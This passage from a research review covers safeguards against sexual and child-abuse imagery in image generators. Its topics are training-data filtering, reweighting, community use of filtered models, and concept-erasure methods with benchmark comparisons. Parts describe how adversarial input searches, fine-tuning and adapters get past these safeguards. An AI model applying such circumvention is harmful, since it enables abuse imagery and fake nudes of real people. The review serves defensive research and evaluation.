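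A nudity filter may do better than this, since telling whether someone is naked is usually easier than telling whether they are 17 or 19. For child filters, Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which pictures contribute to a model's ability to produce abuse images. If a picture of a distant figure on a beach contributes little, developers could concentrate on detecting the pictures that contribute more.

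### What a filter takes with it

Filtering can change how a model depicts subjects the developer didn't mean to affect. OpenAI saw this when it trained one version of GLIDE, a model that preceded DALL-E 2, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI then checked the captions in DALL-E 2's training data and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

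OpenAI suspected two causes. The web may show women in sexualised settings more often, so even an accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifier may also have been more likely to label a picture as sexual if it showed a woman.

Its remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. If a filter removes three-quarters of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures from an evenly split dataset, cats will outnumber dogs two to one. Counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected subject, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability $P$ that a picture came from the unfiltered data instead of the filtered data, and gave each remaining picture the weight

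$$w = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

A picture with $P = 0.8$ is of a kind four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it gets a weight of 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad subjects, such as women. A more powerful one might have learned exactly what the filter removed. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels.

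Reweighting cannot bring back a subject that the filter has removed entirely. It could also give extra weight to nude pictures that the filter missed, because they closely resemble the ones it removed. A developer would be wise to have people check the pictures with the highest weights.

For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the most explicit material, partly to keep more pictures of women. It could do this because it also checked prompts and finished images on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on such checks and would do better to keep a strict filter and reweight the remaining images.

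Some side effects of child filtering, including the older-looking mothers that Creţu and colleagues noticed, depend on the dataset. The researchers trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of LAION-Face and CC3M, then asked each model for 50 pictures of a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground". Koltermann (2026) explains in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that the unfiltered models often drew a mother with a baby, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women more often in the style of a painting and had trouble with playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model could still draw playgrounds, probably because more than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

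False alarms were only part of the cause. When Creţu and colleagues used filters that wrongly flagged far fewer pictures, the LAION-Face model's images of women and mothers no longer looked older or more like paintings. But the CC3M model now produced fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly did not detect these changes, so developers need to test subjects that often appear alongside whatever they remove.

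### Checking by hand and keeping a record

A developer can estimate how much a filter missed by having people check a random sample of the pictures it kept. In the earlier example with the middle threshold, the filter keeps about 923 million pictures, of which 1.8 million are nude. A random sample of 10,000 should contain about 20 nudes but could easily contain as few as 11 or as many as 28, so the estimated total could range from 1 million to 2.6 million. That is accurate enough to detect a broken filter, but not to tell which of two good filters missed less.

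CSAM is far too rare to find by random sampling. LAION's 2,236 matches amount to about one link in 2.6 million. For nudity, staff can find more mistakes per hour by reviewing images that scored just below the threshold, but they cannot tell from this sample how many mistakes remain overall.

A useful record would name the classifiers, thresholds, and hash lists used, with the date of each list, and give the number of pictures removed in each category and an estimate of how many remain. LAION published most of this for Re-LAION-5B. Anyone with an old copy of LAION-5B can compare it with the new version and delete whatever was removed. The comparison does not show which links led to abuse images, because LAION removed tens of millions of other links along with them.

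Companies that release open-weight models disclose much less. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it filters out "multiple categories of nude and pornographic material" and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. It gives no thresholds, quantities or error rates for the filter, though it publishes some test results for the finished models.

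Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers the year to April 2025, mentions in-house and open-source classifiers. The company also checked "a subset" of its current training data against hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation and found no CSAM. The report does not give the subset's size, so the result is hard to interpret. The company also says it does not collect data from adult websites. This is sensible but not sufficient, because some of the known abuse images in LAION-5B came from mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

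Alibaba is even vaguer about Wan, the open-weight family that accounted for most of the sexual videos in the searches by Kamachee and colleagues. In its technical report on Wan 2.1, the company says only that it used "computed NSFW [not safe for work] scores" to filter inappropriate content from all its training data. Kamachee and colleagues asked for details and got no reply. Alibaba may have set its threshold too high, its classifier may have missed too much, or users may have added the sexual content later by fine-tuning. Without the threshold and an estimate of what the filter missed, outsiders cannot tell which of these explains the videos.

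## What data filtering achieves

A developer can't tell how often a finished model will generate nude pictures just from how many the filter missed. Comparing released models gives only a rough idea, because companies keep their datasets private and change many other things between models. A better test is to train the same model several times on datasets that differ only in the unwanted pictures they contain, as Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did in *No Safe Dose*.

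### One model, seven datasets

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, of which the LlavaGuard classifier labelled 96,000, or 1.2%, as unsafe. They made one dataset without the unsafe pictures, one with them, and two with extra copies that raised their share to 5% and 9.6%. Three smaller datasets helped separate the effect of the share of unsafe pictures from the effect of their number. The researchers trained an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters on each dataset, using the same settings and number of training steps. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts designed to produce unsafe results.

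The table gives the percentage of pictures that LlavaGuard judged unsafe for the four large datasets.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Removing the unsafe pictures from the original dataset lowered unsafe output by 4 percentage points, or about a fifth. The model still produced unsafe images, although LlavaGuard had found nothing unsafe in the filtered training data. With harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of images as unsafe in every case, which the researchers attribute to its errors. Filtering therefore made no difference to people who weren't looking for such pictures.

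"Unsafe" here covers LlavaGuard's nine categories: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. Most of the unsafe pictures were not sexual.

Three other classifiers gave different totals but also rated the filtered model safest, and tripling the size of the model hardly changed the results. Random variation between training runs may matter more. For the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models five times each. The filtered runs averaged between 14.5% and 19.3% unsafe output, and the unfiltered runs between 21.6% and 22.0%, so the benefit ranged from about 2 to more than 7 percentage points. Several figures in those results appear twice, which suggests a copying mistake. The revised version reports a second training run that came within 0.4 points of the first.

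The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put all 96,000 unsafe pictures into a dataset of only 1 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they shrank the dataset to 1 million but kept the unsafe share at 1.2%, unsafe output was 21.5%, not significantly different from the result for the full dataset. Training for twice as long on data with a 0.6% unsafe share also changed little. This is encouraging for developers with billions of pictures, whose filters will miss millions of unsafe ones. But the largest dataset in the experiment had fewer than 9 million pictures, so the pattern may not hold at that scale.

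Unsafe output also levels off as the unsafe share rises. Reducing the share from 9.6% to 5% lowered output by less than a point, while reducing it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by 4. A half-hearted filter on a badly contaminated dataset therefore achieves little. In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 \times \frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

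Here $p$ is the percentage of training pictures that are unsafe and $q$ is the percentage of outputs that are unsafe. The curve gives a rough idea of what the three thresholds in the earlier hypothetical example would achieve if nudes were the only unsafe pictures in that dataset.

| Threshold | Nudes left, as a share of the remaining data | Unsafe output predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3% | 24.5% |
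| High | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Middle | 0.2% | 17.7% |
| Low | 0.04% | 16.8% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would remove another 145 million harmless pictures and reduce unsafe output by less than one percentage point. These predictions are approximate. The curve has four parameters fitted to seven models, and at a 1.2% unsafe share it predicts 21.9% unsafe output, while the full-size model produced 20.6%. It also combines all nine categories, and a developer trying to prevent NCII cares mainly about two of them.

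### Nudity and sexual content

Filtering worked better on nudity than it did overall. According to the breakdown in the first version of the paper, the unfiltered model produced 454 pictures classed as nudity out of 10,000, and the filtered model produced 271, a drop of 40%. Pictures classed as sexual content fell by a quarter, from 320 to 239. These two drops account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement from filtering.

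Removing very few pictures was enough to get this result. Nudes made up about 28% of the unsafe pictures, or roughly one in 300 of the whole dataset. Pictures of weapons and drugs were more common, at 37.5% of the unsafe pictures, but they accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points, compared with 1.8 for nudity. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while a category such as hate depends more on context. They recommend filtering most aggressively in the categories that depend most on examples.

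They also tested 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year, but nudity stayed roughly level. That would make sense if developers had filtered their data mainly for nudity, though most disclose too little for anyone to check.

These results may not carry over fully to NCII. All the prompts were text, so the experiment did not test whether filtering makes a model worse at undressing someone in a photograph. It probably does, since the model has to draw the body, but the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers also stress that their categories are not legal ones and that they could not lawfully train or test models on illegal images.

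Another weakness is that the training pictures came from other image generators, mostly Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. Nudes from such generators are probably less varied and less explicit than those on the open web. The researchers did train one model on 1.5 million filtered real pictures from the web, but they didn't train one on unfiltered web pictures for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering real pictures helps.

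Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which also contributed computing power. The company filters its own training data, so it would benefit from evidence that filtering works. But the results are not very favorable to filtering, and other researchers can check them by applying for access to the models and labels.

In this paper, filtering also caused no measurable loss of image quality, which is unsurprising because the filter removed only 1.2% of the pictures. The filter Creţu and colleagues used to remove pictures of children took out more than a quarter of each dataset and had side effects on pictures of mothers and playgrounds. A nudity filter with a low threshold would remove more pictures, so its side effects would probably be closer to those of the child filter.

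### What the filtered model could still draw

Friedrich and colleagues tested whether unsafe output remained at 16.6% because LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe training pictures. They built a stricter dataset that kept a picture only if all four classifiers rated it safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the data but reduced unsafe output only to 13.6%. The model trained on filtered web pictures had a higher rate, 23.1%, so the problem was not limited to AI-generated data.

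The researchers think the main cause is composition, in which the model combines things it learned separately. Violence was the largest category in what remained, and a model that can draw people and kitchen knives has already learned most of what it needs to draw a stabbing. Composition explains nudity less easily, because the model must learn what bare bodies look like from some of its training images. It may learn part of this from pictures of swimwear and classical sculpture, and some nudes stay in the training data because no classifier catches them all.

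The text encoder also contributes to unsafe output. Developers of image models usually use an encoder that someone else has already trained on web data, so filtering the images does not change what the encoder has learned. When the researchers replaced the filtered model's encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings, unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP gave 14.7%, so the safety training accounted for about 5 of the 7 percentage points, and the switch to a different type of encoder accounted for the rest.

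Filtering and the safer encoder together cut unsafe output from 20.6% to 9.6%. A developer has to choose the encoder early, because the image network learns to work with it during training. The encoder processes text, so a safer one would probably do little to stop an undressing tool that needs only a photograph.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that the benefit of filtering survives harmless fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a small collection of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data, so the gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. The researchers suggest this may have happened because fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind. These figures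 cover all nine categories, so the benefit for nudity may have held up better or worse than the average.

### A harmless stand-in for abuse images

To study CSAM without making any, Creţu and colleagues used pictures of children wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. They filtered children out of the training data, left glasses in, and tested whether the models could still generate children wearing glasses. The filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their training data, and people judged the generated pictures.

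Filtering made the combination only slightly harder to get. A user needed 12 tries with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model for a 95% chance of at least one success, so roughly one try in four worked. Refining the prompts along the way reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. The few pictures of children that the filters had missed, together with what the models had learned about adults, were evidently enough to produce the combination.

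Raters put the average age of the children in the filtered models' pictures at about 15, compared with between 7 and 8 for the unfiltered models. Some may have been young-looking adults, whom a model can learn to draw without training on pictures of children. The filter therefore did more to prevent pictures of young children, and less to prevent pictures of teenagers, than the number of tries suggests.

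Brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the protection. The filtered LAION-Face model then took no more tries than the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model took one more. The children they generated still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. Filtering also made no detectable difference when the researchers trained models to reproduce a particular child's likeness, which is closer to how people make NCII. That test involved only three child actors and five raters, so it could have missed a modest effect.

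Better filters might not have solved the problem. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tried to make an early version of Stable Diffusion draw Sprigatito, a cartoon cat introduced to Pokémon after the model was trained. None of their prompts worked. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the cat wearing glasses. A scrambled version of the name worked almost as well, so the model was not relying on the Spanish word for "kitten" in the name. The cat's complete absence from the training data had stopped people who only write prompts, but not people who modify the model.

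Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filters offer limited protection to models that companies keep private and none to open-weight models. They tested the filters on a stand-in, images of children wearing glasses, so how far their conclusion applies to real abuse imagery depends on that choice. If a filter cannot keep a model from combining children with glasses, a developer has little reason to rely on it to block anything worse. Passing the test would prove much less, because nobody can try every prompt and modification, and because offenders may want things that the stand-in does not capture.

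The exact numbers don't transfer either. Glasses cover a small part of a face, whereas sexual conduct involves whole bodies and poses, so models this small might need many more than 12 tries. Larger commercial models combine subjects more easily and might need fewer. Sprigatito also looks much the same in every picture, which probably makes it quicker to learn than a subject as varied as nudity.

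Creţu and colleagues expect protection to weaken as datasets grow, both because the same filter leaves more pictures of children in a larger dataset and because models trained on more data are better at combining what they have learned. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unwanted pictures mattered more than the number, which is evidence against the first reason but does not rule out the second.

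The experiment tested only one of the two ways to keep children and sexual content apart. The other, removing nudity and keeping people, is more useful against NCII and might hold up better or worse. A stand-in for nudity in such a test would have to be something people wear or do that a filter can remove from every picture.

### How people used filtered and unfiltered models

Laboratory tests show what a determined user can do with a filtered model, but not how many people will do it. Kamachee and colleagues studied this on CivitAI, where hobbyists share modified models. They compared three generations of Stable Diffusion: the unfiltered version 1, the filtered version 2 (November 2022), and SDXL (July 2023). The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

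| Base model | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual variants as version 2. It is tempting to credit the filter with all of that, but version 2 has far fewer variants of every kind. The gap splits into two parts:

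$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx \frac{75{,}700}{930} \times \frac{0.49}{0.20} \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

The factor of 81 reflects how few people adopted version 2 for other purposes, and the factor of 2.45 reflects how much less sexual its adopters' work was. On a logarithmic scale, low adoption explains about five-sixths of the gap.

The filter may have caused some of the low adoption. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had "abandoned" version 2 because it could not produce sexual content. Hobbyists also tend to use whichever model has the most add-ons and guides, so when people who wanted sexual pictures left, others may have followed.

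But version 2 also had a new text encoder and a higher resolution, and another user complained that it was poor at celebrities and artists as well as sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in the community's tastes may have contributed. The filter may also have driven people away by making the model worse at harmless pictures. Version 2.0's threshold was strict enough to discard many ordinary photographs of people, and a model trained on fewer of them will probably draw people less well. In that case the filter did reduce sexual use, but with a loss of quality that few companies would willingly accept.

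Version 2.1's developers loosened the filter threshold considerably for the last stage of training, yet CivitAI still has hardly any variants of either release. If the filter had been the only obstacle to adoption, some users should have returned with version 2.1, unless the change came too late or the model learned too little from it.

Sexual use returned with SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues believe that Stability AI went back to training on sexual content after the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2. But the company's technical report gives no details, and the main evidence for the change is the same rise in sexual use that it would explain, so SDXL doesn't settle what filtering achieves.

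The factor of 2.45 is better evidence that filtering worked than the factor of 199, although it too partly reflects who chose to use the model. Neither figure shows that filtering reduced the total amount of sexual imagery. Version 1 was still available for free, so anyone disappointed by version 2 could keep using it.

By contrast, people use Wan, Alibaba's family of video models, heavily for sexual video on CivitAI and elsewhere, even though Alibaba says it filtered the training data. On Reddit, Wan accounted for 40% of the search hits that Kamachee and colleagues found in sexual forums and 16% of those in general forums. They conclude that the filtering was not a strong safeguard.

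That is a fair judgment of the outcome, but the filter itself may not be to blame, since CivitAI hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at generating sexual content. Testing the original Wan model without adapters would help determine whether the filter failed. If the model readily generated sexual scenes, the filter was probably at fault. If it didn't, Wan would suggest that even a good filter can achieve little once enough people want to modify a model.

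Competition from other models may explain much of the difference between the two cases. People who wanted sexual pictures had no reason to modify Stable Diffusion 2 while version 1 could already make them. Wan was popular for video of every kind, so modifying it was worth the effort.

### Why researchers disagree about open-weight models

Creţu and colleagues say that filtering gives open-weight models no protection, while Kamachee and colleagues call it a substantial barrier to misuse. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about what counts as protection. Kamachee and colleagues cite the experiment with glasses and accept that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to produce sexual content.

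Creţu and colleagues consider a defence to have failed if a capable person can easily get past it. This is a sensible standard for CSAM, given how determined the offenders are. Kamachee and colleagues consider how many people will make the effort to get past a defence. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, and an extra step may put some of them off. Kamachee and colleagues cite a parallel from research on online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find it.

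The comparison with piracy is reasonable but limited, because with an open-weight model most of the extra effort falls on the first person to publish a working adapter. CivitAI's 186 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2 show that some people made that effort, though the count doesn't measure how well those variants work.

The evidence from Stable Diffusion also comes from a time when people could easily avoid the filtered model. If every good new model were trained on filtered data, people would have no easy alternative, but more of them would have a reason to modify a filtered model with an adapter, as they may have done with Wan. Comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion can't show which effect would be larger.

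Neither side of the disagreement gives developers a reason to leave pornography in the training data. Filtering lowers the rate at which an unmodified model produces nudity, and it makes at least one person do extra work before others can misuse the model. The disagreement matters more when a company claims that filtering is enough to justify publishing a model's weights. To support that claim, the company would need to know how much longer it takes to teach nudity to a filtered image model than to an unfiltered one. Kamachee and colleagues rely partly on research into filtering biological text out of a language model's training data, and they acknowledge that researchers do not yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

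## Suppressing content the model has already learned

If a finished model can draw nudity, its developer can use concept erasure, which changes some of the existing weights, instead of training a new model. Erasure usually takes between a few seconds and a few hours, so a developer can also use it after filtering, to reduce any nudity the filtered model still produces. The main doubt is whether erasure removes the ability to draw a nude or only breaks the link between that ability and certain words.

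### Reversing the noise prediction

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), published in 2023, needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy. The frozen copy looks at a partly noisy picture and predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions shows which way the word moves the picture, and ESD trains the second copy to move it the opposite way. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the formula for the target, which in simpler notation is

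$$e_{\text{target}} = e(\text{none}) - k\,[\,e(\text{concept}) - e(\text{none})\,]$$

Suppose at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.8 with "nudity". If $k = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.8 - 0.2) = -0.4$. If $k = 0$, the target is 0.2, so the word has no effect. A larger $k$ pushes the picture further from nudity.

The change is bigger in practice because image generators amplify the effect of a prompt. They multiply the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by a guidance scale, often 7.5, and add the result to the unprompted prediction. The original model would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.6 = 4.7$. The trained copy would use $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.6) = -4.3$, if its unprompted prediction stayed at 0.2.

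Changing a model's weights to suppress its response to one word can also worsen its response to others. Later methods therefore usually add a second goal, which is for the trained copy to match the frozen copy's predictions on harmless prompts. If the developer gives this goal too little priority, ordinary pictures get worse, and if they give it too much, the model still produces some nudity.

A single word also covers only part of a concept. When Li and colleagues used ESD to erase "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's response to the closest synonym changed considerably, but its response to more loosely related words changed little. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with harmless subjects. After moderate noise was added to the encoded prompt "a photo of church", a classifier still ranked "church" among its top five labels for 91%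 of the pictures. The model evidently associates a concept with a region of possible inputs.

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to train on pairs of prompts that differ only in what the model should forget, such as a named celebrity waving and an unnamed person waving. In a test that erased five kinds of object, this raised ESD's success rate from 89% to 95% for erasing those objects and from 47% to 73% for preserving others.

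### Editing the attention layers

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces training with one calculation. It changes the cross-attention layers, where the image network takes in the encoded prompt. Each of these layers does this with two matrices, one that helps determine where in the picture a word takes effect and one that determines what appears there (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026, *HOSE*).

Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $e$ the encoded concept, $a$ a harmless replacement and $p$ any description that the developer wants to protect. UCE looks for a new matrix $W'$ that treats $e$ as the old matrix treated $a$, and leaves every $p$ alone. It minimises

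$$\sum \lVert W'e - Wa \rVert^2 + \sum \lVert W'p - Wp \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$W' = W\left(\sum a e^\top + \sum p p^\top\right)\left(\sum e e^\top + \sum p p^\top\right)^{-1}$$

A toy example shows how this can harm lawful pictures. Suppose the text encoder represented everything with two numbers, one for "person" and one for "nudity". "Woman" is (1, 0) and "nude woman" is (1, 1). If the developer replaces "nude woman" with "woman" and protects "woman", the new matrix gives the second number no weight. "Breastfeeding", at (1, 0.5), then also produces a picture of a fully clothed woman.

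If the developer adds "breastfeeding" to the protected list, no matrix can meet all three requirements. The best compromise gives all three prompts a nudity value of about 0.17, so "nude woman" keeps a little nudity, "woman" gains a little, and "breastfeeding" loses two-thirds of its original value. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers or more, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but related ones still overlap.

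Wei and colleagues designed HOSE to avoid the compromise by allowing only changes that barely affect the protected descriptions. It restricts changes most tightly in the layers that handle texture and edges, and less tightly in the layers that handle the subject of the picture. HOSE harmed image quality less than UCE did, but it left more of the nudity that matters most, as the results below show.

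### Training against disguised prompts

People can describe nudity without using any word that the developer erased, and software can search for inputs that have the same effect. Adversarial training makes this search part of erasure. The developer looks for an input that makes the altered model respond as the original did to requests for nudity, trains the model not to respond to it that way, and then searches again. AdvUnlearn (2024) works this way, and STEREO (2025) also searches for such inputs before erasing them.

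Li and colleagues tested ESD and AdvUnlearn with an attack that searches for inputs that make each altered model produce the suppressed content. The attack succeeded 76% of the time against ESD and 65% against AdvUnlearn, so AdvUnlearn's adversarial training helped only a little. They attribute this to a poorly chosen target, the word "nudity". Their method, AEGIS, replaces that word in the ESD formula with an input it finds near the centre of all the related meanings. This change alone cut the attack's success rate to 26% for ESD and about 6% for AdvUnlearn.

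An attack of this kind is a fair test of an open-weight model because every user has the weights that the search may need. A fixed list of adversarial prompts is a weaker test because the prompts may have been written for a different model.

### Training on pairs of pictures

Erasure can also start from pictures. In preference training, the developer collects pairs that contain a preferred picture, such as a clothed person, and a rejected one, such as the same scene with a nude. For each picture, let $d$ be the trained model's error in predicting the noise minus the original model's error. Training minimises

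$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_{\text{rejected}} - d_{\text{preferred}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly each pair counts. The loss falls when the model gets better at the clothed picture or worse at the nude one.

In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) argue that DUO, a method based on preference training, can produce pictures that look degraded but still show the unwanted subject. Their reasoning is that a model can easily reduce its training loss by drawing nude pictures badly while still drawing nudity. In their own tests, however, DUO did about as well on nudity as the method they propose.

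Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, use pairs in a way that specifies what the model should draw instead. They started with 109 nude pictures and used an inpainting model, which repaints part of a picture, to add clothes and leave the rest alone. They then add noise to the nude picture and train the model to predict whatever noise would have produced the same noisy picture from the clothed version. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, the target is

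$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_{\text{clothed}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

When the model removes this noise, the clothed picture remains. Xiang and colleagues train the model to do this both with and without a prompt, so the change does not depend on any particular word in the prompt.

Their results suggest that training without a prompt is important. In one test, they measured how often a model generated nudity without a text prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so in 42% of cases before any erasure. After each of eight earlier methods, including ESD, UCE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, the rate was between 39% and 48%, so those methods had barely changed the underlying ability. VisualErase reduced the rate to zero. Xiang and colleagues developed both the test and the defence, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

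Unlike word-based methods, picture pairs require the developer to have nude pictures. The developer can use consenting adult models or synthetic adults, but such pictures of children would be illegal, so the developer would have to hope that erasing adult nudity also works for children.

### Results on the standard prompts

Most studies use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of 4,703 prompts that real users wrote. Researchers generate one picture for each prompt and check it with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. The collection covers seven categories of inappropriate content, so only some of the prompts are sexual.

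Wei and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the same conditions, erasing nudity and violence together. SDD retrains the model, as ESD does, while RECE and SPEED edit its weights directly, as UCE does. The last column gives FID, a measure of how closely a large set of generated pictures resembles real ones, where a lower score means a closer resemblance.

| Method | All exposed body parts | Female breasts | FID |
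|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 236 | 32.6 |
| ESD | 147 | 28 | 45.2 |
| SDD | 156 | 39 | 43.3 |
| UCE | 159 | 38 | 38.6 |
| RECE | 98 | 20 | 40.4 |
| SPEED | 109 | 30 | 37.8 |
| HOSE | 116 | 56 | 34.9 |

The total number of detections is a poor measure of how much nudity remains. Bellies, armpits and feet make up 42% of the detections for the unaltered model, and all three would be visible on a person in a swimsuit. HOSE has a lower total than ESD or UCE but more detections of exposed breasts than either. RECE has the lowest total and the fewest detections of exposed breasts, but it reduces image quality more than HOSE does.

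Papers on newer methods report fewer remaining detections. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), which trains the model with a reward for safe pictures, left 15 of 646 detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *UnHype* (2026) and *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) each left 8 on Stable Diffusion.

These counts are not directly comparable with those in the table, because studies set NudeNet to different levels of sensitivity. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) found 1,234 exposed body parts in the unaltered model and 372 after UCE, both more than twice as many as Wei and colleagues found. The percentage reductions are much closer, at 70% in the 2025 paper and 72% in Wei and colleagues' study, so they are safer to compare across studies than raw counts.

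### Judging what counts as nudity

NudeNet also makes mistakes. Xiang and colleagues found that it often flagged pictures that were censored or otherwise not explicit. They replaced it with a judge built on LlavaGuard, the vision-language model that Friedrich and colleagues used to label training data. The new judge classifies the whole picture by whether it contains recognisable, explicit nudity.

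The choice of judge may explain some large differences between studies. Xiang and colleagues ran the same attack as Li and colleagues, but reported a success rate of 5.6% against ESD, compared with Li and colleagues' 76%. For AdvUnlearn, the figures were 0.7% and 65%. Even for the unaltered model, Xiang and colleagues counted a success in only 40% of cases, compared with Li and colleagues' 100%. The two groups may also have used different versions of the methods, so the judge may not account for the whole gap. An assessor can learn very little from one such figure unless the company also describes how it judged the pictures.

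Detectors of famous faces have similar problems. After Xiang and colleagues erased the singer Taylor Swift from the model, software still recognised her in eight of the pictures that three attacks produced, but the researchers saw no resemblance in any of them.

A stricter definition of nudity can also miss harmful images. VisualErase sometimes draws clothes over a body and sometimes produces a blur, like the censoring on television. The new judge doesn't flag the blurred images because the explicit parts are hidden. That may be too lenient for NCII, since a fake nude of a classmate with a blur across her chest could still humiliate her. The judge also wouldn't flag someone in underwear or a bikini, as in many of the pictures that Grok made.

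*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare methods. The model sees an original picture and four altered versions and picks the best, with instructions to prioritize removing nudity over keeping the rest of the scene. This can rank the methods, but it doesn't show how often the winner fails. To measure that, a developer would need people to check a sample of the model's decisions, including pictures it chose.

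### Damage to other pictures

Researchers usually check for side effects with FID and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt overall. Neither is sensitive to details. If someone asks for three red vases and gets two blue ones, the picture may still look realistic and match the prompt fairly well.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used finer tests. One, TIFA, turns about 4,000 prompts into more than 25,000 questions about objects, colours, numbers, actions and positions. A vision-language model then answers the questions from the generated pictures. Another, GenEval, includes a check on whether the picture shows the right number of objects.

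The table gives some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second column is the share of pictures that contain nudity, averaged over five sets of sexual or adversarial prompts. DES changes the text encoder so that sexual prompts have harmless representations, and SAGE is Yousaf and colleagues' improvement on it. MACE edits the weights of the image network.

| Method | Nude pictures | FID | TIFA score | Right number of objects |
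|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.2 | 76.3 | 36.9% |
| RECE | 18.1% | 17.5 | 74.8 | 30.9% |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 62.6 | 18.8% |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 69.9 | 20.9% |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 71.6 | 31.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 63.1 | 27.2% |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 75.4 | 34.4% |

DES appears to improve the model by FID alone, but its TIFA score fell by almost 5 points overall and by 13 points on food. AdvUnlearn suppressed nudity best, but its TIFA score fell by 13 points overall.

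Yousaf and colleagues blame the way these methods change the text encoder. An encoder normally gives different prompts clearly different representations. Training it to give sexual prompts harmless representations also draws the representations of other prompts closer together, so the image network distinguishes "two dogs" from "three dogs" less reliably. They found that DES reduced the spread of representations by about a fifth overall and by about a third for food, the most affected subject.

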